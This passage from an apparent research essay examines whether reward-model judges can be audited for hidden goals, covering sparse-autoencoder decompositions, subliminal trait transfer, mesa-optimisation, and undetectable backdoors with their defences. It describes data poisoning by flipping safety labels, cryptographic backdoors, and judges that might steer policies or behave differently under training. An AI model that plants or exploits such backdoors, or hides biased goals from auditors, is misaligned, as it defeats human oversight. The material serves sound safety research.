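The explanations were incomplete, as the researchers admit in their post. Removing the five strongest web-address features did not close the reward gap between an answer with an address and one without. Removing the four features for thanks lowered the inflated rewards considerably, but most of the variants they tried still scored above the plain answer. They spent only a couple of hours trying to close such gaps and examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, out of roughly 155,000, so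 better tools and more time might have explained more. It is less encouraging that the SAEs fitted worst in the later layers. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that late activations, especially in a reward model, may not be a sparse sum of features at all. The highest layer they tried was layer 20 of 28. The decomposition is exact only at the last vector, and if the fit keeps getting worse above layer 20, that is also where it is least reliable.

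Another commenter asked whether the SAEs had been necessary. A developer can read the high-scoring answers, notice that many of them say thank you, add a thank-you to a new answer and watch the score. Laboratories already find faults this way, such as a preference for long answers. Riggs replied that features help to isolate an effect. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length may also remove its final full stop, which the model rewards separately, and the list of active features would reveal the accident. This is a fair defence of SAEs as an aid to experiments, but it is a weaker claim than that they account for the score.

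### A reward model without a remainder

One way to get rid of the remainder is to build a model that cannot use it. Zhang and colleagues did this with SARM, short for Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, threw away all the layers above, and attached the value head directly to the feature strengths. The score is then

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

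with one learned weight per feature. Whatever the SAE would have failed to rebuild never reaches the head, so the sum is the whole score. In the worked example the 0.4 would have to belong to some feature or disappear.

The design did not reduce accuracy in the one comparison that tests it well. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements, the SARM version cut from an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6. An ordinary Skywork reward model, built on the same size of Llama with all its layers, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. SARM's lead over Skywork came mostly from mathematics and questions with several acceptable answers. It scored lower than Skywork on safety, at 91.3 against 94.2. The depth of the cut matters a good deal. In a smaller Llama with 28 layers, the score was 36.2 with the SAE at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21.

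SARM also allows simple corrections. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while other answers' scores barely changed.

However, an exact sum is only as informative as the names of its terms. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named each feature after reading passages that activate it. The feature it described as derogatory and offensive also responds to a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. One sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both a feature named "Calculations and programming" and another named "General advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

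Another problem is that they freeze the SAE but keep training the layers below it, so those layers can learn to activate a feature for any reason that improves the predictions, regardless of what it originally meant. They named the features after training, but this catches a change of meaning only if it shows in the passages that GPT-4o reads. A backdoor could activate the feature for ethical considerations whenever a trigger phrase appears, and if no passage contained the phrase, the feature's name would stay the same. When the researchers replaced the SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4, so most of its accuracy does not depend on readable features.

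### Using features to find the data that matter

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, left the reward model as it was and used an SAE to study what it had learned about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety, and fitted an SAE with 16,384 features three quarters of the way up. For each feature they added up its activity on the preferred answers, $a_i^+$, and on the rejected ones, $a_i^-$, and computed

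$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C}$$

where *C* is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest values, positive or negative, for their relevance to safety. The researchers kept 32 that got the top rating. In a check on 500 features, human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

The researchers tested whether the 32 features meant anything by using them to choose which training labels to corrupt. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the features favoured the preferred answer, reversed the labels of the highest-ranked pairs, and trained a new reward model on the altered data.

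| Labels reversed in the 1-billion-parameter model's data | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, chosen by the size of the score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 0.5%, chosen by features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5%, chosen by features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

About 500 well-chosen labels lowered the model's safety accuracy by nine points and left its chat accuracy almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the features capture something real about safety, but it also means an attacker could use the same method to make a model less safe. The method had a smaller effect when used for repair, where removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy by about two points in each model.

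There is little direct evidence that the features affect the score. Shi and colleagues multiplied one feature's activity by five, which raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. They call this test preliminary and list the small models and single domain as limitations. Also, $s_i$ measures how well a feature separates preferred from rejected answers, not how much it contributes to the score. A feature can separate them perfectly and have almost no weight in the value head.

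The feature names can mislead here too. The top-ranked feature has a value of 0.59, so it is more active on the preferred answers, perhaps because it responds to refusals that mention harm. But GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, so an auditor who trusted that description would expect the feature to lower the score.

### Score changes that do not matter

Michaud, Gleave and Russell made an early version of the case for auditing the scorer in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They studied small networks that had learned to predict reward in simple games, and argued that such networks may be easier to understand than the policies trained on them, because an objective can be simple while the means of achieving it are complicated. They expected this difference to grow as agents become more capable.

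Researchers examined scoring networks with saliency methods, which measure how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. In one game, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block on an 11 × 11 grid, and it covered the block when it got there. The saliency maps suggested that the network's output depended only on the picture after the move, and not on where the goal had been. The researchers guessed that the network returned a high value whenever no goal block was visible. They confirmed this by deleting the block from the picture, after which the network returned a value close to 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal. In Seaquest, an Atari game, another network's output depended mainly on the score display at the top of the screen.

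The method has succeeded so far. But when the researchers put two goal blocks in the grid, the faulty network's outputs changed completely, yet a policy trained on them still did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal now earned about 0 instead of 1, but everything else earned slightly less than 0, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Saliency methods treat every change in the output as equally important. But doubling all the rewards changes every output without affecting the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes can be a small change with a large effect. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their tools flag real problems together with many irrelevant ones, and warn that such tools may also give a false sense of security.

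An auditor of a language reward model has reason to explain score differences between answers to the same prompt instead of raw scores. If the reward model adds two points to every answer about chemistry, the policy can't exploit this because it doesn't control which prompts it gets. An auditor who studied raw scores across prompts would find a strong "chemistry" feature and might waste time investigating it.

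### How much a score can carry

The narrow output also seems to let little information through. A preference label picks one of two answers, so it carries at most one bit. A set of 77,000 labels, roughly the size of the one used to train SARM, carries at most 77,000 bits, or 9.6 kilobytes, about as much as a plain text file of 1,600 words. Most of that capacity is already in use. If the auditor can predict 95% of the labels from the answers alone, the unpredictable part is at most 0.29 bits per label, or 2.8 kilobytes in total.

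Scores carry more information than labels. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training policies, has the policy write several answers to each prompt and compares their scores within the group. Scores can rank a group of eight answers in 40,320 orders, so each ranking can carry up to 15.3 bits. In a run that scores a million answers in groups of eight, the rankings alone could carry about 240 kilobytes.

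These ceilings are low compared with free text, but they offer little protection because a judge doesn't have to describe a goal to a policy that already has the concept. Picking one goal out of a million familiar ones takes 20 bits. The practical question is whether a policy learns to prefer a goal from scores on unrelated text.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that something similar happens with text. They gave a model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. They called this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instead had a neutral student write the numbers and a biased model only judge them. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. The student wrote five continuations of each sequence. The researchers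 told the judge that it loved cats, lions or pandas, then computed how much more probable each continuation was under those instructions than under neutral ones. They labelled the continuation with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. In a second condition, they swapped the labels.

They then trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. When they asked it multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, the gap between the normal and the swapped students was 13.3 points for cats and 13.2 for lions, but only 1.4 for pandas. A second round narrowed the gaps to 8.2, 9.6 and 0.2. When the researchers instead trained the student to imitate the preferred answers, the first-round gaps were much smaller for cats and lions, at 1.2 and 2.3 points, and about the same for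 pandas, but all three widened in the second round. The abstract's statement that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds is therefore true only of the imitation runs.

Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per sample, which is a little too low, since choosing the best and worst of five answers has 20 possible outcomes, or 4.3 bits. They also used an unusual method to read the judge's preferences, taking them from the probabilities of whole sequences. When they instead asked the judge in words which of two answers better reflected its inner preferences, the effect became erratic. With the bias only in the judge's instructions, the normal student leaned towards cats more than the swapped student did on none of the questions, and towards lions more on 12%. Success would mean well over half. Both students still leaned towards these animals more than the control did on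 most questions, so this is not a clean null result. With a judge fine-tuned to love the animal, the effect went in the expected direction for lions and pandas but not for cats.

### A trait in the scores during reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested the more common arrangement, in which a policy learns from scores on its own answers using GRPO. Their students were models with 1 to 2 billion parameters that wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. Because training shifts a student's preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge, each run had a twin with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. Kim and Choi measured how far the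 twins had drifted apart after 80 training steps.

They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students' lists did not meet the validity standard. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal at a false-discovery rate of 5%, and one more narrowly missed that threshold. The remaining 28 showed no established effect, although 17 of them had at least 16 pairs of runs each. The successful cases include lists of numbers, which cannot contain any letters of an animal's name.

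The effects are small. In the established cases, the relative probability of the two animal names differed between the twins by 2% to 18%. The students' freely sampled answers shifted in only two of the twelve combinations the researchers sampled, and the evidence for those shifts was weak after they accounted for the number of combinations.

The evidence about the cause is stronger. Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed. Training on the shared part alone changed the student as much overall as before, but the trait no longer passed to it in either of the two combinations they tried. In another test, they replaced the eight scores in each group with ranks, and the transfer did not detectably change. The order of the answers therefore carries the trait, and a developer can't block it by rescaling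 or rounding the scores in ways that preserve that order.

Transfer depended heavily on the match between judge and student. With a judge from the other model family, none of the combinations reached the threshold, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges. The animal still affected those judges' scores, but it raised the scores of different lists, which did not move this student towards the animal. Choosing a judge from another family therefore looks like an easy precaution, though failing to detect transfer in these experiments doesn't show that it can't happen. Transfer is a greater concern for developers who build the reward model and the policy from the same base.

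In the last experiments, the judge preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers instead of animals, while the students still wrote only syllables or numbers. The student's preferences had measurably shifted by the end of training in six of twelve combinations, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. A judge's unwanted disposition can evidently reach a policy through text with no visible connection to that disposition, but this doesn't happen reliably, and the policy sometimes shifts in the opposite direction.

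It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary reward models. A log-probability draws on the judge's whole output distribution at every token, whereas a value head reads one direction at the last token, and neither study tested a value head. The erratic results with a spoken verdict hint that a narrower output may carry less of the signal. For an audit, the size of the signal matters more than its route. Kim and Choi found that the trait made up between 0.4% and 4% of the judges' total effect on the student. In the worked example, the SAE left 20% of a score difference unexplained, which is at least five times that share, so a trait of that relative size could fall entirely within the unexplained part.

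In the syllable lists, each judge favoured strings that shared letters with its animal's name. In the number lists, each judge favoured larger or smaller numbers, depending on its animal. An auditor can measure such patterns before training starts by comparing the judge with a reference judge that lacks the trait. To do the same for a model with an unknown hidden goal, an auditor first has to find a reference model that lacks that goal.

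### Judges that write before they score

Everything so far concerns models that go straight from the text to a score. Many generative judges write out their reasoning first, and for them the single number exists only at the last step. If *x* is the input, *t* the written reasoning and *v* the verdict, then

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, t)$$

The auditor can still decompose $P(v \mid x, t)$, the probability of the verdict "A" or "B" given the input and the reasoning, but the result may be trivial. If the reasoning ends by saying that A is clearer and more accurate, the features behind the verdict will mostly represent that remark. Explaining why the judge wrote the remark would be more informative, but that depends on $P(t \mid x)$, a distribution over free text. The same input can also lead to different reasoning and a different verdict on the next run. As with a general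 agent, the auditor has to choose which sentence to explain.

The reasoning is still useful evidence. An auditor can delete a sentence or replace it with its opposite and see whether the verdict changes. If no such edit changes the verdict, the stated reasons probably didn't produce it. Shi and colleagues make the related point that when judges justify their preferences in words, the justification leaves the internal features behind the decision unexamined.

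A judge's written reasoning does not increase how much information can reach the policy if developers pass on only the verdict. Some developers also train the policy on the judge's critiques. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 200-token critique can carry up to about 3,400 bits. The policy is then also learning from another model's text, which is the setting in which researchers first found subliminal learning.

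## The bounded task: whether a narrow job leaves less room for a hidden goal

A model that only judges text has no obvious use for a plan. It reads an answer, returns a score and stops, and training doesn't reward or penalize it for anything that happens afterwards. Step 3 of the argument depends on this, and assumes that training gives a model roughly the machinery its task requires, so training on a bounded task is unlikely to produce a hidden goal. The best-known theory of how goals could arise in training supports part of that assumption, but it also suggests that judging a general assistant's answers is a more varied task than the single-number output makes it seem.

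### When training favours search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. The definition concerns how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network can return excellent scores because training selected good rules of thumb, even if it contains no search or objective.

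Their main argument is that search becomes more useful as situations become more varied. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess or Go most positions are new, and strong programs search through possible moves. The researchers put this into a simple model that measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation the model meets, and divide the rest among the *N* situations. Training then favours the *x* that maximises

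$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is a million bits and *f*(*x*) = 5*x*². With 10 situations, the best *x* is 1, and fixed rules supply almost all of the roughly 100,000 bits available in each. With 1,000 situations, the best *x* is 100, and search supplies about a tenth of the total. With 100,000 situations, fixed rules alone would supply only 10 bits each, so training does best by putting all of *P* into search, which supplies 447 bits each. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model relies on questionable assumptions, and they offer theoretical considerations instead of experiments.

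A reward model meets some of the researchers' other conditions for making learned search less likely. They expect limits on running time to discourage learned search and stored intermediate results to encourage it, because searching takes many steps. A reward model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers and keeps nothing from one input to the next. A generative judge that reasons in writing has more room to search, since it can write down a partial result and return to it. The researchers also suggest restricting the tasks that developers train a system on to make learned optimisers less likely, which is close to step 3.

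But a model with a restricted output can still have a broad task. The reward model for a general assistant has to judge proofs, poems, medical advice and computer code, so its inputs vary about as much as the assistant's do. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a model that has to predict people, who often pursue goals, may develop mechanisms it can reuse to pursue goals. Preference labels record human choices, or another model's imitation of them, so predicting people is a large part of what a reward model does. The argument that a narrow job leaves less room for a hidden goal therefore applies much better to a spam filter than to this kind of reward model.

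Even if a judge searches, the search need not serve a hidden goal. To decide whether a chess move deserves two points or three, a judge might look several moves ahead, with an objective that concerns the game. An auditor has more reason to worry about a search through possible scores and the effects of giving each one, and nothing about scoring chess moves would lead training to produce that kind of search.

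### Designs built around a bounded task

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind with goals. LessWrong defines such a service as one that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A reward model fits this definition almost perfectly because it returns one number after one pass. But the definition describes a narrow interface and doesn't specify what the service contains.

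*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal that uses narrow reward models. Developers train a reward model and an agent together for a single domain, and the agent halts when it meets a situation too unlike its training. People also inspect the internals of both, perhaps to check that the reward model performs no optimisation at all and that the agent optimises only for the current step or episode. Narrowness makes this inspection easier, but the inspection is still needed because Hubinger leaves open whether the reward model would develop optimisation of its own. He also notes that a narrow system may not be useful enough to compete with general ones.

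*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It is a research plan rather than a working system. Such a system could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. The researchers want a training objective that does not depend on the system's effects on the world. They also want the objective to have one correct solution, so that more computing power brings the estimates closer to the right ones.

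An estimate can still change what it describes, as when an election forecast affects the vote. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would put questions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. In that world, no answer has consequences that the system could aim for. (A guardrail's false alarms would remain hard to check, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.)

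Ordinary reward models have part of this protection. In Bradley–Terry training, the loss compares scores with labels that already exist, so the later effects of a model's scores don't change its loss. This protection weakens when developers train a policy on the scores, collect labels on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them, because the old scores have influenced the new training data. Reward models are also further from having one correct solution, because many scoring rules fit any finite set of preferences, and some of those rules differ sharply on text that nobody labelled.

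### What different hidden goals would need

The phrase "hidden goal" can cover mechanisms of very different complexity. A judge may have a constant bias towards some content. It may apply a rule that changes the score only in certain circumstances. Or it may steer, meaning it represents what a score will cause and chooses the score for that effect.

A conditional rule needs no planning. Let *a* be 1 if an answer recommends a certain company and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be 1 if some trigger is present. One unit of a network can then compute

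$$\Delta = 6\,\max(0,\; a + c - 1.5)$$

which adds 3 points when both hold and nothing in every other case. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 units of a similar kind in its MLPs. The network also has to recognise the company and the trigger, but a classifier much smaller than Llama can recognise a name and a phrase.

Steering is far more demanding, because the judge would need some grasp that its scores train a policy, a prediction of how a higher score would change that policy, and an objective for the result. A reward model would have to do all of this in a single pass. The online exchange *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* gives an extreme example of an answer chosen for its effect. A medical system tells a patient that he will soon die in terrible pain because it predicts that hearing this will lead him to kill himself, which would end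 the disease. A reply in the exchange is that a tool would tend to work out its answer separately from how to present it. A bare score has no presentation, so a judge could steer the policy only by changing the number. That would make the score wrong as a judgment of the answer, and an auditor can look for wrong judgments.

| | Constant lean | Conditional rule | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge needs | To recognise the content | To recognise the content and the condition | To predict what its scores will do to a policy, and to have an objective for the result |
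| Trace in the scores | A shift wherever the content appears | A shift only when the condition holds | Different shifts that favour the same outcome and vary with cues about how people will use the scores |
| Trace inside the model | A feature that affects the score | A component that is active on the trigger and quiet otherwise | A representation of training or of the policy that affects the score |
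| Whether a bounded task removes it | No, though it makes the lean easier to measure | No | It removes most of the training pressure towards steering, but perhaps not the ability |

The bounded task is therefore a reasonable argument against steering but hardly one against the other two. Even for steering, the argument covers only what training on scores would produce, and a judge may already have the knowledge it needs to steer from the general model that developers built it on.

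### Two judges that agree on every audited answer

Suppose two judges give identical scores to all million answers in an audit. None of the answers mentions Norvik, an invented web-hosting company. One judge treats Norvik like any other host, and the other adds half a point to every answer that recommends it.

Whether the biased judge has a goal depends on how it computes the half point. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from an objective that the system actually uses in a search. The judge's behaviour appears to serve Norvik, but if the half point comes from one weight on a feature for the company's name, the judge has no goal of its own, though somebody else may have one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a contractor who supplies the US tax authority with a fraud classifier that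 is 90% accurate and contains a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The contractor has the goal, and the classifier only has to recognise the people on the list.

The biased judge could instead add the half point because it predicts that a policy trained on its scores will send customers to Norvik. Its scores could be the same either way on every answer that anyone has tried.

The difference hardly matters to the decision to reject the judge, because a policy learns the same thing from the same scores and an audit looks for unintended dispositions as well as objectives. It does matter for predicting what the judge will do next. If Norvik changes its name, a judge with only a weight on the old name will stop favouring the company, while a steering judge that can tell which company it is would favour the new name too. If developers subtract the half point, a steering judge might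 start marking down Norvik's rivals. An auditor who finds the half point should therefore test how the judge scores answers about a renamed Norvik and about its rivals before trusting a simple correction.

The extra half point is easy to find if someone thinks of varying the company. Putting 500 company names into each of 200 answers gives 100,000 texts, which take under two minutes to score at 1,000 a second, and Norvik's average would be half a point too high. The judge's task is just as bounded if the half point instead depends on a particular combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about the prompt, but covering every combination multiplies the work by about a million, so the test would take more than three years.

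### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can make the search harder still. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. They ask whether the bank could detect a backdoor in the classifier it receives. The classifier's task is as bounded as any reward model's, and its output is narrower.

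Their theorem about testing from outside assumes that one-way functions exist, which a computer can evaluate quickly but not reverse. Almost all modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. If it holds, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored classifier with a secret key for any training procedure. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's output by slightly changing an input. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries the classifier can distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

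The researchers also prove that, for one kind of network, even an auditor who has all the weights and the training data has no efficient test that can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

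Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it does not extend to a reward model made from Llama. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a related result for a restricted class of deeper networks, where even unlimited computing power would barely help to distinguish a tampered model from an untampered one.

These theorems concern deliberate sabotage by whoever trains the model. They give no reason to think that ordinary training would hide a goal so well. General agents are at least as vulnerable to this sabotage as classifiers, so the theorems don't reverse the comparison between the two. But they do show that an auditor who knows only that a model's job is small and that it passed every test cannot conclude that it has no backdoor, although step 3 can seem to support that conclusion.

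### Removing or catching a backdoor

A defence can also work without detecting the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a method that averages a classifier's outputs over slightly altered copies of an input. If the correct answer changes smoothly as the input changes, the averaging neutralises triggers that are small compared with the alterations. But a trainer who knows the size of the alterations can plan a larger trigger.

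The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes a way to remove backdoors without looking for them. Its example is a program that adds numbers (with wraparound, like hours on a clock) but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the procedure picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of the two results, which cancels *u*. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so the majority answer from 101 repetitions with different values of *u* is right about 99% of the time. An attacker who corrupted one sum gains little, because the procedure rarely uses the program to compute that sum directly.

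This works because addition lets a defender replace one hard question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions for classifiers when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple functions such as shallow decision trees. The proofs make assumptions only about the true labels, so they hold no matter how maliciously the model was trained. A narrow task can therefore help a defender if its correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Nobody has shown that essay quality follows such a rule, and a developer who knew one would have less need for a language model to grade essays.

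In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender a different advantage by letting it see the suspicious input. In their game, an attacker receives a random input as a trigger and alters a classifier so that it gives the wrong answer on that input but behaves normally on almost all others. The defender then receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered one with its trigger, and must say which pair it has.

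If the classifier belongs to a class simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, a defender can protect against a backdoor. The defender uses the suspect classifier to label many small samples, trains a new classifier on each, and has the new classifiers vote on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 misses it about four times in five, so most of the new classifiers never learn it. With unlimited computing power, defence is possible for any class, provided the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs, and that share must be smaller for more complicated classes. With realistic computing power, provably no defence works for general circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation.

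For decision trees, a faster defence checks how the classifier reached its answer. On random yes-or-no inputs, each question along a path through the tree halves the share of inputs that continue down it. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes the answer for one input in a trillion. Then the trigger must pass through at least 20 questions in either the original or the altered tree, while fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary inputs pass through that many. A defender who flags every input that reaches 20 questions will catch nearly every trigger with few false alarms. Similar checks are harder for other kinds of model. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that misbehaves on exactly one input, although each part of the formula receives only common patterns.

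The researchers study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. They note that the analogy is imperfect because such a model's trigger need not be random. Retraining on the model's labels is also a weak remedy if ordinary training produced the problem. They are more hopeful about methods that inspect the mechanism, and note that developers can use the full training history. For a judge, this suggests that a simple computation would help an auditor more than a narrow interface. A decision tree and an 8-billion-parameter reward model can return the same verdicts, but only the tree has paths that an auditor can count.

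### How far a judge's errors reach

A reward model's task ends when it returns a score, but its effects continue in the policy. Suppose a policy recommends Norvik in 10% of its answers about web hosting, and developers train it with the biased judge. Suppose also that training favours high scores as strongly as in the earlier standard-penalty example, so that an extra *r* points multiply the odds of an answer by $e^{2r}$. A half-point bonus multiplies the odds of a recommendation by *e*, or about 2.7, and the share rises to 23%. With a 3-point bonus it would rise to 98%. If people ask the finished assistant a million questions about hosting each year, the half-point bonus produces 130,000 extra recommendations a year, even if the developers have deleted the judge by then. If the policy is an agent with a company credit card, it may also buy the hosting itself, whereas the judge could only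 score answers.

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* warns, in discussing a system trained only on science and mathematics, that a model which considers nothing outside its sandbox could still create other models that do. A reward model's scores are normally used to help create another model, a policy that acts in settings the reward model never encounters.

The judge's influence is limited because it can reinforce only what the policy writes at least occasionally, so it cannot teach an elaborate scheme that the policy never produces. A single score also changes the policy very little, so a steering judge has to push in the same direction over many separate inputs. An auditor can measure the effect of this consistent push by counting how often the policy recommends Norvik. Comparing about 125 hosting answers from before training with 125 from after it would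 usually reveal a rise from 10% to 23%. A conditional rule is again harder to catch this way, because the policy may show the learned behaviour only under the same condition.

Training therefore weakens the third premise more than any theorem about backdoors does. The backdoors in those theorems require a skilled saboteur, but ordinary RLHF can pass any consistent bias in a reward model on to the policy.

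### Whether judges stay bounded

Developers also have reasons to give judges larger tasks. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that AI systems that only do computation to support people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act. Gwern argues that choosing actions even helps a system learn, for example by letting it choose which data to learn from. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AIs to be effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies build agents because customers want them.

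*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses its owner's resources, the best plan may be to let the tool act, because the tool is one of those resources. This argument does not apply to a reward model, which cannot propose a plan. It could apply to a judge that writes advice on improving the system it judges.

Drexler replies that agents are one kind of product among many. The EA Forum quotes him as denying that they are a "natural or necessary engine of progress". He does not dismiss the dangers of agents, and a post titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes their importance. Others reply that most of a language model's ability comes from predicting a fixed body of text, so even an agent depends largely on a component that learned without acting. There are also many possible systems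 between one that only gives advice and one that acts freely. A trading program, for example, can operate without human approval and still have very few actions open to it.

These replies are fairly persuasive about AI in general, but an auditor only needs to know whether a particular judge has stayed bounded. The pressure Gwern describes already applies to judges. A judge that runs a piece of code can catch errors that it would miss by only reading it, which is one reason for developers to build judges that use tools. They can get part of the benefit without making the judge an agent by having a fixed program run the tests and pass the results to the judge as text. The judge still returns one score for one input. But developers will still be tempted to let the judge choose its own tests, because it would then catch some errors that the fixed program misses.

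## How much of a model's computation can be explained on a narrow distribution

Step 5 of the argument is that, with the same effort, an auditor can explain a larger share of a scoring model's computation than of a general agent's. This could be true even if the scoring model is a general assistant underneath, because the auditor only has to explain what the model computes on the inputs it will judge. But researchers measure the explained share in at least three ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

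### Three measures of coverage

The most common figure is the share of variance explained. For an activation vector *x* and an SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$, it is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where Var adds up the variances of all the coordinates over a sample of tokens, whether or not they affect the score.

The share of the score recovered is more useful for an audit. The auditor puts $\hat x$ back into the model in place of *x*, runs the remaining layers and measures how much worse the scores become. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use a version for language models, which carries over to reward models if *L* is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs:

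$$1-\frac{L(\hat x)-L(x)}{L(0)-L(x)}$$

Here *L*(0) is the loss when zeros replace the activations. A reward model that receives only zeros gives every answer the same score, so it assigns each answer in a pair a probability of 1/2, and *L*(0) is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the loss is 0.45 with the real activations and 0.49 with the SAE's reconstructions, the SAE recovers about 84% of the model's improvement over guessing.

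The same formula penalizes errors less in a language model. Replacing the activations with zeros makes a model like Llama give all 128,000 tokens the same probability, for a loss of 11.8. If reconstructions raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.3, the formula would give 97%, even though the model would be noticeably worse. In an experiment that O'Neill and colleagues cite, researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

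A third measure is the share of features that a person has read and understood, which can be high even when the score recovered is low. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced how Pythia-70M, a small open language model, makes a verb agree with its subject across an intervening clause. They chose a circuit of 86 nodes, few enough to annotate by hand. With everything outside that circuit held at its average value, the model kept 21% of its performance on the task, so understanding every node in the circuit would explain only about a fifth of that performance.

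### Dictionaries trained on one domain

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a narrow distribution makes a model easier to explain. They trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (some 50 million tokens), using activations from layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The SAEs had between 16,384 and about a million features. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text for the same models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity, and also recovered more of the model's loss. If a general SAE explained 70% of the variance, a medical one would explain between 80% and 90%, depending on whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

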